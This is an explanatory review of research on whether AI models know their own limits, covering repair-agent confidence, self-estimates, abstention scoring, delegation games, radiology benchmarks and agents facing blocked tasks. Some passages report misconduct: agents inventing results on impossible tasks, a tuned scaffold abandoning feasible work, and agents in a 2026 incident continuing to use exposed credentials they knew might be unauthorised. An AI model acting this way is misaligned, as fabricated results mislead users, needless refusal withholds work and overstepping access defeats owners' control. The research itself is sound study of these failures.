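Each agent had up to 70 tool calls per repair. After every call it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its patch. The instructions said that the researchers were judging the accuracy of the estimates rather than the repairs. Ten systems, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, went through 499 of the 500 tasks. (One had a technical fault.)

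Most of the ten systems predicted their own success little or no better after working on a task, although reading the code, finding the fault and running some tests should have helped. Every system was overconfident, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident. The final estimates separated successes from failures significantly better than the first ones in only four systems, all from OpenAI. Systems that used hidden reasoning did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

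The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on the repairs that would succeed, so discrimination improved at first. Their confidence then rose slowly on the repairs that would fail, and discrimination fell below its starting level. Such an agent's forecast is most useful a few steps into the job, after it has looked into the problem but before it has grown confident about everything. Several of the models recovered some discrimination when the prompt asked them to reflect on the finished patch.

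Faults in the benchmark explain some of the measured overconfidence. OpenAI's audit found serious faults in at least 82 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, and many of these problems' tests reject working patches. If a test rejects an agent's correct fix, the agent looks overconfident for having given itself a 90% chance of success. These faults could account for up to about 16 percentage points of the gap between estimated and measured success rates.

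### Before and after the patch

Kaddour and colleagues used harder repair tasks, drawing 100 at random from SWE-bench Pro. The changes these tasks require average 107 lines across 4.1 files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted them. A second agent, running on the same model as the first, made the estimates. It could read the files but not change them or run code.

This second agent made its estimate at several points. Before the work, it saw the issue and the project. During the work, it saw what the first agent had done after a quarter, half and three-quarters of its steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the patch, prompted either to judge whether the patch was correct or to look for bugs.

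| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actual success rate** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After a quarter of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| After half | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| After three-quarters | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Ordinary review of the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Review looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

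Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate for the same 100 repairs fell from 64% to 17% during the work, then rose to 61%. In fact, 27% of the repairs succeeded. The fall might have been useful if it had been steeper for the repairs that failed, but it was slightly steeper for those that succeeded. Across the three models, the average estimates for successful and failed repairs stayed within five percentage points of each other during the work, so stopping a repair whenever the estimate dropped would have stopped successful repairs as well as failed ones.

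Estimates of success fell during the work in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, whereas the Sonnet models' estimates rose in Barkan and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments used different models and tasks. Barkan and colleagues also questioned the agent doing the repair, while Kaddour and colleagues questioned an observer and told it to consider signs of confusion. That instruction may have encouraged the observer to see an unfinished job as one in trouble.

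These figures depend even more on the quality of SWE-bench Pro than the earlier ones do on that of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's later audit reportedly found serious faults in about 30% of the public tasks. If the sample is typical, and if every faulty task rejected a good patch, the true success rates would be 65% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 52% for Gemini 3 Pro and 57% for Claude Opus 4.5. All three would still be below the estimates from the ordinary review, but the gap would shrink from 38 points to 8 for GPT and from 34 to 4 for Claude. Assuming that every faulty task rejected a good patch is extreme, since some of the rejected patches were surely bad. The systems were probably still overconfident, but it is uncertain by how much.

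Discrimination was poor at every stage. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, with 95% confidence intervals where Kaddour and colleagues give them:

| | Before the work | Ordinary review | Review looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

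In all three models, estimates made before the work discriminated slightly better than the ordinary review, although the reviewer had a patch to examine. Kaddour and colleagues find this consistency suggestive but acknowledge that none of the differences is statistically significant. The consistency is weak evidence, because even if there were no real difference, all three results would favor the same method one time in four, and more often than that because the models share the same 100 tasks. Most of the intervals also include 0.5, so the experiment doesn't establish whether these estimates carried any information.

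If the effect is real, a plausible-looking patch may distract the reviewer from what made the task hard. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work began, the estimating agent put the chance of success at 45%, because the task depended on the exact name of a setting in another program, which the agent could not look up. It raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

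Telling the reviewer to look for bugs sometimes had the opposite effect. In an ordinary review, the reviewer gave a one-line patch for the book catalogue Open Library an 85% chance of being correct, but this patch failed too. When told to look for bugs, the reviewer followed the new data further through the program, found that a later function would discard it, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

The bug-hunting prompt reduced overconfidence in every model, but it could have done so in two ways. It could have helped the reviewer to find real faults, in which case the estimates for bad patches should have fallen more than those for good ones. Or it could simply have made the reviewer gloomier about everything. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates fell by 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones, so the prompt seems only to have made the reviewer gloomier. Rescaling the ordinary estimates reduced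 the calibration error to 0.01, against 0.30 for the bug-hunting review, and needed no second review. (An error that small is easy to reach, because giving every task the average success rate would also do it.)

For the other two models, the prompt may have helped the reviewer find faults. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points on good patches and 16 on bad ones, and Gemini's fell by 5 and 18. With only 27 and 22 good patches, neither difference is statistically significant. A bug-hunting review cost 52 cents, compared with 23 cents for an ordinary one.

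Using predictions from several models would not have helped much. If an estimate over 50% counts as a prediction of success, all three models' predictions before the work agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

Since the estimates came from a second agent, it is questionable how far they concern the model itself. In a smaller comparison on 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, by 23 and 19 points respectively. GPT's patches succeeded more often on the full set of tasks, so both models may have been responding partly to quality. Both were overconfident about each other's patches as well as their own, so bias towards their own work can't be the main cause of the overconfidence.

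### Models that rate themselves too low

*LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, December 2026) reports "quick experimental results" from asking current models to estimate their own score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one number. Recent models underestimated their scores. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores, although they are at opposite ends of Anthropic's range. Fable 5.2 appears to be one of the two highest-scoring models on the index, judging by *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), while Anthropic recommends Haiku 5.5 for the simplest high-volume work, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (thezvi).

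Without the standing instructions that normally tell a chatbot which product it is, the models named the right family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their size or version. Variengien then gave them access to the web and a programming tool to test their own abilities. Their estimates hardly changed, and most of the change came from models working out when their training data ended and inferring that they must have been released later.

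Variengien suggests that a model's picture of itself may come more from training text about earlier models than from its own behaviour. Models make millions of attempts at very hard tasks during training, but they seem to retain no record of how those attempts went. A model trained on a lot of text about last year's systems, and none about itself, would be expected to describe itself as if it were one of them. His results are consistent with this idea but don't prove it.

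A larger study, *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found that language models underestimated their own knowledge of single facts. It examined backtesting, in which an analyst tests a forecasting method on past events. A language model that already contains the outcome can appear to forecast well when it is only recalling. Some analysts guard against this by asking the model what information it has. To test this safeguard, Qian and colleagues collected 2,226 American economic facts dated from 1999 to 2026, such as monthly inflation, share prices and interest-rate decisions.

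For each fact, a model first had to pick the right value from a short list. Inflation in June 2023, for instance, was 3.0%, and the alternatives were 2.8%, 3.2% and 3.4%. A separate prompt listed each value twice, once with a statement that the model knew it and once with a statement that it was guessing. To measure knowledge, the researchers excluded numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. This left 1,340 facts, on which random guessing would score about 27%.

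GPT-5 answered 76% of these correctly but claimed to know only 38% of the full set. For example, it said it did not know Intel's share price at the end of January 2021, then "guessed" the exact figure, $55.51. Among facts from before its knowledge cutoff, it correctly answered 75% of those it claimed not to know. A backtest would therefore still contain many remembered answers after an analyst removed everything GPT-5 claimed to know.

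GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 also claimed too little knowledge, but Llama-3.3-70B claimed slightly too much. Its accuracy fell to chance for facts after mid-2021, yet it still claimed to know about events up to early 2023. Two small Qwen models claimed to know roughly 70% of the facts but got 36% or 37% right.

GPT-5 may have been less mistaken than it seems when it denied knowing answers. Picking a share price from four options is easier than recalling it, and someone with a 75% chance of picking correctly might reasonably decline to say "I know". When GPT-5 did claim to know a fact, it was right 95% of the time, which suggests it applied a strict standard for "know". The model might have seemed less underconfident if Qian and colleagues had asked for a percentage, and they note that such questions could give different results.

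When the prompt asked GPT-5 to predict the value, it claimed prior knowledge in 39% of cases. When the prompt also gave today's date as one before the event, the share dropped to 1%, while accuracy went from 76% to 75%. The model was still using what it had learned about the outcome but almost never said so. A strict standard for claiming prior knowledge doesn't explain why the claims changed so easily.

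The claims were somewhat informative. Among facts from the same period, GPT-5 was 18 percentage points more accurate on those it claimed to know than on the rest. The difference was 39 points for GPT-4o, although it got far fewer facts right (50%). Here too, the model that got more facts right was worse at distinguishing what it knew from what it didn't.

### Whether the findings conflict

The experiments differ in which models they tested and in what those models had to judge:

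| Study | Models include | What they judged | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and colleagues | ChatGPT-4, Gemini | Score on a set of questions | Too high |
| Barkan and colleagues | GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Chance of completing a programming task | Too high |
| Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 | Chance of repairing a bug | Too high |
| Qian and colleagues | GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4o | Whether they know a fact | Too low in these three |
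| Variengien | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Haiku 5.5 | General level on an index | Too low |

Qian and colleagues found that models underestimated themselves on particular facts, so models do not simply overrate themselves on particular tasks and underrate themselves in general. The kind of task probably matters as well. A model may have learned in training to be cautious about exact figures, which people often misremember, but not about computer programs.

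A model's position on an index also differs from its chance of success, because the position is a comparison with other models. Moore and Healy found that people who attempt a difficult task tend to overestimate their own score while believing that they did worse than others. A model could likewise predict that it will repair 70 bugs out of 100 and still place itself among the models of a year ago, if it predicted that those models would also repair 70. Its mistake about how hard the bugs are would be consistent with its mistake about its own standing.

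When the models were released may explain part of the difference. Suppose that successive models in a family all give an average estimate of 70% on the same benchmark because they were trained on much the same text about AI. A model that completes 35% of the tasks is overconfident by 35 points, while a later one that completes 90% is underconfident by 20. The steady fall in overconfidence among Claude models in Barkan and colleagues' first experiment is consistent with this explanation, but Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate of 99% is not. If its estimates had reflected the abilities of older models, it should have predicted that it would fail most of those repairs.

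Of the five studies, only Variengien's used models from late 2026, so the others' figures shouldn't be read as estimates for those models. Slight evidence suggests that these newer models still overrate some of their work. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards. Anthropic's report on both, quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes Mythos 5.2 as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and prone to exaggerate how original a small variation on existing work is. This is only loosely comparable to the five studies' results, because it concerns the value of an idea rather than the chance of completing a task.

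The findings would conflict if one model made both errors about the same work. A researcher could check this by giving Fable 5.2 a hundred new repair jobs and asking it, in separate sessions, to estimate its chance of completing each job, the total number it will complete, and the total a named older model would complete. If its chances on the individual jobs added up to 70 but it expected to complete 40, the two estimates would be inconsistent, and at least one would be wrong no matter how many jobs it completed.

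## Experiments on whether AI systems stop, ask or decline at their limits

An agent may estimate that it has a 40% chance of repairing a bug and start work anyway. The estimate is then of little use to the agent's owner, because the damage from a failure depends on what the agent does. Researchers have therefore also tested how AI systems behave when they can decline a task, hand it to someone else or report that it is impossible. To score these tests, they need a standard for when declining is the right choice.

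### When declining pays

Suppose that a test gives one point for a success and zero for declining, and takes off *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a failure. The examiner chooses *t*, a number between 0 and 1. If an agent has a probability *p* of succeeding at a task, its average score from an attempt is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

This is positive when *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than *t*/(1 − *t*), or equivalently when *p* is greater than *t*. To get the highest score, the agent should therefore attempt the task only if its chance of success exceeds *t*. This scoring applies the break-even rule for accepting paid work, so a loss of 9 points per failure again makes the threshold 90%.

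Take a model that faces 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of answering 40 of them correctly, a 70% chance on another 30, and a 30% chance on the last 30. Its average total depends on the penalty and on how many it answers:

| Loss for an error | Answers all 100 | Answers the best 70 | Answers the best 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 | 38 |
| 1 | 36 | 48 | 36 |
| 9 | −220 | −40 | 20 |

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out this kind of rule for machines that read printed characters. Such a machine can reject a smudged letter and leave it to a person, which is worse than reading it correctly but better than misreading it. Chow showed that the machine should reject a character whenever the probability of its best guess falls below a threshold, which depends on how bad each of these outcomes is. No other rule makes fewer errors for the same number of rejections. His 1970 paper describes how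 errors fall as rejections rise.

Chow's result assumes that the model has the right probabilities. If a model can't tell which questions it will get wrong, the best it can do is answer everything when the penalty for a wrong answer is low and nothing when it is high.

### A robot that learns when to call a person

An agent that can ask for help has more than two options. Connor Basich, Shlomo Zilberstein and their colleagues have developed a method of planning for robots in this position, which they call "competence-aware systems" and first described in 2020. The robot chooses both an action and how much human involvement to have. In the basic version there are four levels:

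1. A person takes over.
2. The robot proposes an action and waits for approval.
3. The robot acts while a person watches and can override it.
4. The robot acts alone.

A delivery robot, for example, may at first have to ask a person before it pushes any closed door. Each time the person approves or refuses, the robot updates its estimate of how likely approval is for that kind of door. If people nearly always approve pushing light doors, asking about them wastes time, so the planner moves to a higher level of autonomy for them and keeps asking about heavy ones. The designers can limit which levels the robot may use in each situation, so it doesn't have to learn by damaging things.

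This method defines the robot's competence at an action as the level of autonomy that would be best if the robot could predict the person's responses perfectly. Supervisors entrust work to trainee doctors in a similar way, with a similar weakness. The robot learns what its supervisor will accept, so it will ask too often if the supervisor is nervous and too rarely if the supervisor is careless.

An agent that can get help for a small penalty should be much surer of success before acting alone than an agent with no one to ask. Suppose that a success earns 1 point, a failure loses *L* points, and asking loses *c* points but guarantees success. Acting alone is then better than asking only if the chance of failure is below *c*/(1 + *L*). If *L* is 1 and *c* is 0.2, the agent should act alone only when it is more than 90% sure of success. With no one to ask, 50% would be enough.

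### Scores that reward guessing

Many AI benchmarks have no penalty for errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is one reason models make things up. Horokh and Rizzo (2026) give an example in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai. Claude Sonnet 4's suggestions for what "PGGB" stands for included "Pacific Gas and Electric Company", which doesn't fit the letters, and "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau", which doesn't exist.

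The argument has two parts, and the first concerns a model's initial training on text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern that a model could use to work them out. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the newly trained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Their proof relies on the Good-Turing estimate, which uses the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample to estimate how likely the next item is to be one the sample doesn't contain.

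Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases. In the second part of their argument, Kalai and colleagues explain why it often doesn't. If an error and an "I don't know" both score zero, guessing can only help, as it does for a student in an exam without negative marking. They looked at ten popular benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. On SWE-bench, one of the other nine, an agent that says it can't fix a bug gets the same score as one that submits a broken patch.

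OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for a general audience, compares two of the company's models on short factual questions:

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |

GPT-5-thinking-mini is slightly less accurate than o4-mini. But if a correct answer earns one point and an error loses one, it scores −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini scores −51. GPT-5-thinking-mini gave only two fewer correct answers and 49 fewer wrong ones, so the questions it declined were probably mostly ones it would have got wrong. It still guessed too often under this scoring, since declining every question would have scored zero.

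Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the penalty along with the question. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a revised version of the paper published in *Nature*, calls this an "open rubric" and acknowledges that penalties for errors are an old idea. Kalai and colleagues want open-rubric versions of existing benchmarks because developers give less attention to separate hallucination tests. An open rubric is also a useful test of self-knowledge. An examiner can ask a model the same questions with a penalty of 0, then 1, then 9. If the model has useful information about its limits and acts on it, it should answer fewer questions as the penalty rises and get a larger share of those answers right.

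Giving credit for declining also sets a threshold for how confident a model should be before it answers. If declining earns *a* points, a correct answer earns 1 and an error earns nothing, the threshold is *a*. *VB* (2026), a benchmark on what is visible in images, gives 0.25 points for declining, nothing for an error, and points equal to the model's stated confidence for a correct answer. Each question has two possible answers, so a model that guessed at random and claimed complete confidence would average 0.5 points, twice what it would get for declining. The scoring therefore gives a model no incentive to decline or to state its confidence honestly.

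Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, responded to the 2025 paper with an article in The Conversation. He argued that users would abandon a chatbot that often said it didn't know, and that estimating uncertainty well would require much more computing. This objection is commercial and doesn't rebut the argument about scoring. But if he is right about users, developers would have a commercial reason to encourage guessing even after every benchmark had changed. His objection is weaker where errors can do serious harm, as in medicine.

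OpenAI claims in its summary that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. That is true, but a model that always abstained would also never hallucinate. Whether abstention makes a model more useful depends on how well the model can identify the questions it would get wrong.

### The Delegate Game

Christopher Ackerman devised the Delegate Game for *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* to test whether models know their limits without asking them how confident they are. Models are trained on a great deal of human writing about doubt, so they can produce a convincing statement of uncertainty whether or not it reflects anything in their own processing. Ackerman borrowed the approach from research on animals, which can't report their confidence but can opt out of a difficult trial.

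He first gave each model all the questions, to find out which ones it could answer. In the game, the model first sees which of 50 earlier questions an imaginary teammate got right. It then answers each new question itself or delegates it to the teammate, aiming for the highest team total. The model should therefore delegate whenever the teammate is more likely to be right.

Suppose a model can answer half the questions and its teammate gets 60% right, whichever questions the teammate receives. The team will score 60% if the model delegates everything, but 80% if it delegates only the questions it can't answer.

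Ackerman tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on science and general-knowledge questions. He controlled for features that make a question look hard, such as its topic, its length and how difficult people had rated it. After this, the correlation between a model's choice to answer and whether it had been right in the first test was at most 0.3, which means correctness accounted for at most about 9% of the remaining variation in the choices.

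Some of those earlier right answers were lucky guesses, which lowers the correlation. For models whose probabilities for each option were available, Ackerman could measure how uncertain they had been in the first test. This uncertainty predicted their choices better, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model. More recent models generally did better on both measures, so they seem to have and use some information about their own uncertainty.

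Most teams still scored well below what the better of their two members would have achieved alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever led its team to a higher score than that, and it did so on two of the four sets of questions, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points.

One reason is that some models, especially OpenAI's, hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record. Others relied on misleading signs of difficulty. Several, for instance, were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. The game also changed the models' answers. When they chose to answer, nearly 30% of their answers differed from the ones they had given in the first test.

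Ackerman's earlier report on the game, *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too much, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated too little. The pattern was much the same in a version without a teammate, where a model could only answer or pass, so misjudging the teammate doesn't explain it. These models apparently have a general tendency to answer or to hold back, perhaps acquired in training. A low team score can therefore result from a badly set threshold, as low earnings could in the contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues.

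### Radiology cases with the option of "I don't know"

Radiologists can abstain by passing a scan to a colleague. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and Kaza, 2025) introduced the first version of a test of difficult scans, built by researchers at Ashoka University in India. Expert radiologists diagnosed 83% of its 50 cases correctly, and the best AI model diagnosed 30%. Two months later, the same laboratory reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro got 51% right, compared with 45% for trainee radiologists.

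The second version, RadLE 2.0, adds a test of whether a model can tell when to leave a case to a person. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports the results for 16 models on 200 cases. For each case, a model gives a diagnosis and rates its confidence from 0 to 4, or says that it doesn't know. A correct diagnosis with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one with high confidence loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. Out of a maximum of 2,000 points, a panel of radiologists scored 988.7 and the best model scored 758.

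Three different models came first on the laboratory's three measures:

| Measure | Leading model |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Google's Gemini 3 Pro |
| Score weighted by confidence | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 |
| Readiness to hand cases over | Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro was nearly as accurate as the radiologists, so its lower ranking on the weighted score must come from how it used its confidence ratings and the option to decline. According to The Decoder, several other models would have scored much better if they had declined more often. This was clearest for open-weight models and models trained specifically for medicine, which attempted nearly every case and were often confidently wrong.

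The weighted score reflects accuracy as well as self-knowledge. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, a model that answered every case with full confidence would score 758 by getting about 69% of them right, even if it had no idea which ones. If gains and losses also match at the lower confidence levels, a model gains nothing by honestly reporting moderate confidence, because its best strategy is to claim full confidence whenever its chance of being right is above 50% and to decline otherwise.

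The handover measure comes closer to what a hospital needs. It combines the reliability of a model's diagnoses, the number of cases the model handles alone and how well it passes on uncertain ones. A model can't do well on all three by declining everything. The Decoder's conclusion that models lack any sense of their own limits is stronger than the scores support. Testing that conclusion would require a measure of discrimination, such as each model's AUROC. The laboratory has announced a full paper.

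A model that rarely escalates patients can be worse than using no model and escalating everyone. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* compares 20 models on 900 medical cases against a baseline of escalating every patient. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 73.5, but the next four models were too close to separate from it. Llama 3.1 8B scored −116.6, which was worse than the baseline. AI models, including some of those ranked, wrote the reference answers, so the order of the leading models means little until doctors have checked those answers.

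### Recognising a blocked task and acting on it

In a quiz, an agent can decline before it does anything. In longer work, it may discover halfway through that a file is missing or that two instructions conflict. Researchers at the software company Salesforce studied this situation. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, started with tasks that an agent could complete, some from Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, and some from a simulated retail business. They then made blocked versions of three kinds:

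- **Infeasible:** something the task needs doesn't exist. One request asks the agent to recover eleven records when only five ever existed.
- **Ambiguous:** the instructions conflict or leave out something essential.
- **Trap:** the task looks possible until the agent reads some information during the work, such as a record showing that an order belongs to a different customer.

An agent running on GPT-5.5 attempted 64 blocked Terminal-Bench tasks. To handle a blocked task correctly, it had to identify the obstacle, avoid inventing a finished result, formally abandon the task and give the right reason. It identified the obstacle in 54 tasks (84.4%) but met all four requirements in only 26 (40.6%).

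So on 28 of the tasks, the agent noticed what was wrong and still didn't respond correctly. Some of those failures may have been less serious than others, since an agent would fail whether it explained the problem without formally abandoning the task or invented six records. The gap also varied between runs. When Chen and colleagues reran the agent before trying to improve it, the gap was 21.9 percentage points, half the original 43.8.

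AI agents have also recognised problems outside such tests without acting on them. Chen and colleagues cite OpenAI's investigation of a 2026 incident in which its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. One agent acknowledged that using some exposed credentials might be unauthorised, but the activity continued.

They then tried to close the gap by changing the agent's scaffold, which they call a harness, without retraining the model. An automated search proposed changes to the prompts, the order of steps and the rules for stopping, and kept whichever version scored best. One search counted only how well the agent handled blocked tasks. A second also gave credit for completing feasible ones. The table shows how the agent did on retail tasks that the searches hadn't used:

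| Scaffold | Blocked tasks handled correctly | Feasible tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 of 32 (25.0%) | 19 of 32 (59.4%) |
| Selected for abstention alone | 8 of 32 (25.0%) | 9 of 32 (28.1%) |
| Selected for both | 10 of 32 (31.3%) | 19 of 32 (59.4%) |

Selecting for abstention alone cut success on the feasible tasks by more than half and didn't improve the handling of new blocked tasks. The same scaffold had raised correct handling from 42.2% to 60.9% on the retail tasks used in the search, so it had apparently adapted to those particular tasks. Surprisingly, the agent doesn't seem to have lost the ten feasible tasks by formally abandoning them, since the paper's chart shows no such false abstentions. It may have become too hesitant to complete the work, or the changes may have interfered in some other way.

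Each result comes from one run per task. A drop of ten tasks out of 32 is more than chance usually produces, but a gain of two is not. The two searches also started separately and took different random paths, so the difference between them may not come entirely from what they rewarded. Rewarding abstention alone reduced task completion less on Terminal-Bench, where the agent completed 55.6% of feasible tasks with the scaffold selected for abstention alone and 63.7% with the one selected for both.

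Traps were the hardest kind of blocked task. Even on a more lenient measure that didn't check the stated reason, the agent handled none of the 11 new retail traps correctly with any of the three scaffolds. This is worrying for long jobs, where many obstacles appear only after work has begun.

Chen and colleagues also wrote a scaffold that checked the state of the computer and filed the notice of abandonment itself, so the agent didn't have to recognise anything. A check only for whether a notice existed would have given the agent credit for 53 of the 64 tasks, although it had written none of the notices. That score would reflect the competence of the whole system rather than the agent's own judgement, though an owner might be happy with the arrangement because the job stops when it should.

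Asking the agent once to reconsider helped on retail tasks. The agent corrected about 58% of its wrong judgements about whether a task was feasible and reversed only 2.5% of its right ones. On Terminal-Bench, the agent corrected none of its failures to abandon blocked tasks when asked to reconsider, and it reversed about 13% of its correct decisions to abandon them. The retail and Terminal-Bench results aren't directly comparable because the researchers scored them differently.

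### Impossible tasks and tasks beyond the agent

"This task is impossible" and "I can't do this task" are different claims. No agent can recover six records that never existed, and anyone who read the log carefully could notice that they never did. Recovering eleven damaged records that do exist may be possible for one agent and too difficult for another, so only the second task tests whether an agent knows its own limits. Chen and colleagues call the ability they measure "self-awareness", but most of it is understanding the task.

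A user needs a different response in each case:

| The task is | The agent should | This tests |
|---|---|---|
| Within the agent's ability | Do it | Competence |
| Feasible, but the agent will probably fail | Hand it to someone else | Self-knowledge |
| Impossible as described | Explain what is missing | Understanding of the task |

If an agent reports that a task is impossible when the task is only beyond its own ability, the user may give up on work that a programmer could finish in an hour. If it reports that a task is beyond its ability when the task is actually impossible, the user may pay for a stronger agent that will also fail.

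The Salesforce study covers the first and third rows but not the second. Under its marking scheme, an agent should attempt every feasible task, whatever its chance of success. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of completing a feasible repair, and a failure would do as much harm as a success would do good. Under the abstention rule, the agent should decline, but Chen and colleagues' scheme would count that as a mistake. To test self-knowledge, a researcher would add feasible tasks that other systems complete reliably and this agent rarely does, and give it credit for handing them over.

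Judging well whether tasks are feasible also doesn't guarantee completing them. In separate sessions, Chen and colleagues asked for the probability that each retail task was feasible. The AUROC of these estimates was 0.631 with the original scaffold, 0.858 with the scaffold selected for abstention alone, and 0.825 with the one selected for both. The scaffold selected for abstention alone gave estimates at least as good as those from the one selected for both, but completed fewer than half as many feasible tasks.

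### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

A model may also decline a task because its developer doesn't want it to do such tasks, and a test of self-knowledge has to exclude those refusals. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document on how their models should behave, and both cover limits of ability as well as forbidden requests.

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 says Claude should be calibrated, conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has, and should admit uncertainty or ignorance where it matters. The document compares good conduct to that of an excellent professional, who knows the limits of her expertise and handles them responsibly. If Claude meets an obstacle during long autonomous work, such as a failed test or a refused permission, it should beware of reasoning its way to a conclusion that lets it finish some version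 of the task. It may report that it can't see a way to do the task as specified. When it declines part of a task, it should make that clear and not present a weaker result as its best effort.

The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models to express uncertainty when doing so would affect what the user does, especially when the stakes are high. They rank outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

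This ranking puts declining between being right and being wrong, as the abstention rule does, but it doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, so it is consistent with any threshold from just above 0% to just below 100%. Anthropic's constitution gives no number either. Leaving the threshold open is reasonable for a general-purpose model, since a wrong film recommendation does much less harm than a wrong dose. But a company that needs a 90% threshold can't assume that either document will produce one. It has to state the threshold in its instructions and then test, as with an open rubric, whether the model declines more often when the stated penalty for an error rises.

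## Where the predictions come from

When an agent estimates its chance of fixing a bug, the estimate may reflect only how hard the bug looks, or it may depend on the agent's own internal state, such as whether it can recall how the relevant library works. The difference matters most for bugs the agent is unusually good or bad at fixing for its general level, because those are the bugs on which its owner would gain most from asking the agent itself.

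### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

Philosophers say people have privileged access to their own minds. A student worrying about her grandmother in class knows what she is thinking, while her classmates have to guess from her behaviour. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a test for language models. A model with privileged access should predict its own behaviour better than a second model can, even if both were trained on the same examples of that behaviour.

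Most of the questions are about small features of an answer. For example, the researchers ask a model to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". In a separate session, they show the model the same prompt and ask what the second character of its answer would be. If the model would continue the list with "Togo", the correct prediction is "o". Asking for a feature of the answer prevents the model from passing by just answering the original prompt.

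Without special training, the models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common response. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of tasks from 32.6% to 49.4%. They also trained other models to predict each model, using the same number and mix of examples. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. GPT-4o also predicted itself more accurately than Llama predicted it, so the results aren't just due to one model being better at making predictions.

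In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model further to change its behaviour, without giving it any new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions about itself shifted to match the new behaviour, which wouldn't have happened if it had only memorised facts about how it used to behave.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may work out its answer internally and then read off the feature it was asked to predict. For example, it might arrive at "Togo" and report that the second letter is "o". This would explain why models struggled to predict features of long outputs, such as stories. It would also limit what the method can reveal about competence, because a model could correctly predict features of a wrong answer without recognizing that the answer is wrong.

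*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tested predictions of correctness and found no such advantage. Across models from five families, with between 3 and 72 billion parameters, a model was generally no better than other models at predicting whether its own answers were right. The paper also reports a version of the test without any special training, in case training had hidden the advantage, and again found none.

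Even the original result has been hard to extend. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeats the comparison with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Both models learned from the same data to predict how one of them would respond to changes in its prompt, and neither predicted its own responses better than the other model did. Another 2026 experiment with the same two models did find an advantage for self-prediction, but on a narrower task about hints in the prompt. The effect may be fragile, or it may take more training to appear across a broad range of tasks. These models are also much smaller than the ones Binder and colleagues used.

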